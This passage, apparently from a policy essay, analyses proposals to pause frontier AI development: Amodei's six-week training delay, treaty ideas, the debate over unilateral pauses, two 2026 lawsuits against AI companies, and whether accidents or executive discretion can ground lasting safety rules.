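Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter; Parekh reports that Amodei himself thinks it is rarely more than six to twelve months. A purely American slowdown would use up the lead before the safety work was done, so the slowdown has to include China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the Americans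 were serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

One of the agreements Yudkowsky would accept turns an unconditional demand into rules. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and place large groups of AI chips under international inspection. The treaty adds definitions, inspectors and an amendment procedure to the ceiling Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. The pause could therefore have become a rule without conditions, but companies would only sign a conditional version.

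The success of such a treaty would depend on China's willingness and on verification. Verification is easier because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, and because only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. But as algorithms improve, they need fewer chips each year, so a fixed ceiling weakens over time and hidden sites become easier to build. Amodei's third step is global coordination, but he stresses that compliance is hard to check. Neither he nor Lifland can point to a negotiation that has tested whether such a treaty could work.

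A separate dispute in November concerned whether a company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander favours a pause but argued against what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he would rather have those companies in front. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that in practice this was the same plan as wanting America to win because we are the good guys and so should build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thought that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

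The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) applied the same principle to the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond anyone's control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that outcome by 84 days. He objected that Amodei wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days but would adopt it only if competitors had to do the same. Häggström argued that a person on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

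Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offered a compromise. A company would stop its frontier training on terms that suited its own organisation, move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume if nobody followed. Some made-up numbers show why this is easier to justify than stopping for good. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company stays in the lead, 20 per cent if it drops out and a careless one leads, and 2 per cent if everyone pauses. Let *q* be the probability that others follow. Stopping for good reduces the risk only if

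2*q* + 20(1 − *q*) < 10, so *q* must be above about 56 per cent.

If the company instead resumes after a few months, having lost only part of its lead, the risk after a failed attempt might be 11 per cent rather than 20. Then

2*q* + 11(1 − *q*) < 10, and *q* need only be above about 11 per cent.

People who disagree about AI disagree about all the numbers on which the answer depends. But Karnofsky's argument from collective action is much stronger against a permanent unilateral stop than against a trial one. Irving also doubts that a company's promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a pause, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have stopped. Anthropic's staff had the same trouble with ambiguous evidence about capability thresholds.

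### Two lawsuits

In autumn 2026 the companies were sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down and, in a separate case, for failing to stop. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, and Altman had replied that safety work did not need to wait for one.

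American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the most serious antitrust offences, and a good motive is little defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Plaintiffs must prove an agreement, however, and executives who publicly favour the same thing have not necessarily made one. Each company also remains free to slow down on its own.

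The law therefore discourages the kind of pause that would work best. A joint rule with a threshold, a date and a penalty for breaking it would best solve the collective action problem, but it would also give an antitrust plaintiff the strongest evidence. It is much safer for a chief executive to publish an essay explaining what his own company will do and expressing hope that others will follow. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but would have welcomed guidance from regulators, which might be enough if it specified what companies could discuss.

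The other lawsuit renews the original demand to stop. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want a court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' leaders on the danger.

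A judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice under this law. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they themselves lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. A judge may also think that a question this large belongs to the legislature. The suit is still awkward for three of the companies, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their lawyers must now explain why this does not make the business unfair, and will presumably point to the safety frameworks.

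### Would an accident do more?

Another argument against the frameworks is that their success could prevent a ban. Politicians usually restrict a technology after it has hurt people. In 1962 the United States Congress tightened the rules on new medicines after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and soon closed their reactors. If companies prevent every small AI disaster, the public may see no need for a halt until a disaster happens that nobody can contain.

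History only partly supports this argument. France was also frightened by Chernobyl in 1986 but kept its reactors. After the Piper Alpha fire, Britain required safety cases and continued drilling. Accidents lead to better safeguards more often than to bans, and the politicians who respond may fix the wrong thing. Anyone hoping for a useful accident also needs it to frighten governments without being too large to survive, and has to accept that its victims will suffer for the sake of a lesson.

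The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of how AI companies respond to a warning. It injured nobody, yet Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and OpenAI rebuilt much of its monitoring because of it. A warning can therefore change minds without being deadly, but this one moved them in favour of evaluators, isolation and waiting periods, and no leading company concluded that it should stop for good.

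The attack also took place under a safety framework, so frameworks have not made accidents too rare to learn from. A greater danger is that companies prevent harm without disclosing how close it came. Airlines avoid this because pilots and mechanics can report near misses confidentially, and investigators study the reports without waiting for a crash. If AI companies had to publish their near misses, they could protect people without hiding the evidence for stronger measures. California's law may not cover even an attack like July's, and that is a better reason for concern than the success of safeguards.

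A politician who hears that every major company has a safety framework may be reassured and feel no need to act, whether or not the frameworks prevent anything. Campos raised this worry in 2023. Publishing incidents also partly addresses it.

### An essay as a rule

Amodei's training delay is close to a case of a company holding back a valuable model before anything has gone wrong with it, which the events at OpenAI could not provide. But Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, and no threshold triggered it, although the company had declared its automated research threshold met that same month. Since April 2026 Anthropic has stated in its policy that it may pause when no rule requires it to, and it used that freedom in November.

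The delay has two of the features Weber associated with legal-rational order. A chief executive's office carries the authority to reschedule a training run, and the reasons are on public record. But the delay has no written rule, no impersonal trigger and nobody outside the company to enforce it. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments and hopes to formalise them over time. For now they rest on what Weber called patrimonial discretion, and the same chief executive can end them.

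Amodei's case also has a charismatic element. He opens his first essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and with the cancer he survived. He opens the second with his early career as a biologist. These passages give readers a reason to trust the man who chose a six-week delay, but they don't show that six weeks is the right length. In his "Race to the Top", a company is supposed to teach others by its own conduct, much as Weber's exemplary prophet does, but Amodei relies on competition for staff and customers, while a prophet relies on devotion.

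Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, so investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports this rise alongside growing criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. Investors may have thought that better security was worth a six-week delay, or that the delay was too short to matter. In either case, the delay did not show what Anthropic would do if caution cost its shareholders a great deal.

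Personal authority is sometimes at least as strong as the authority of rules. It produced OpenAI's broadest stop as well as Anthropic's delay, and it can respond to dangers that no one wrote a rule for. It can also lead to rules. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. They had no power to stop anyone, and nobody had yet been hurt, but scientists largely complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on containment measures. The pause lasted because the National Institutes of Health took it over from the scientists, turning the measures into guidelines in 1976 that its grant-holders had to follow.

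Amodei's proposals for legislation invite Congress to do the same. Until it does, the delay ends when he is satisfied. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He has not published what progress would satisfy him, so if the training run starts in January, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it finished the work or lost patience.
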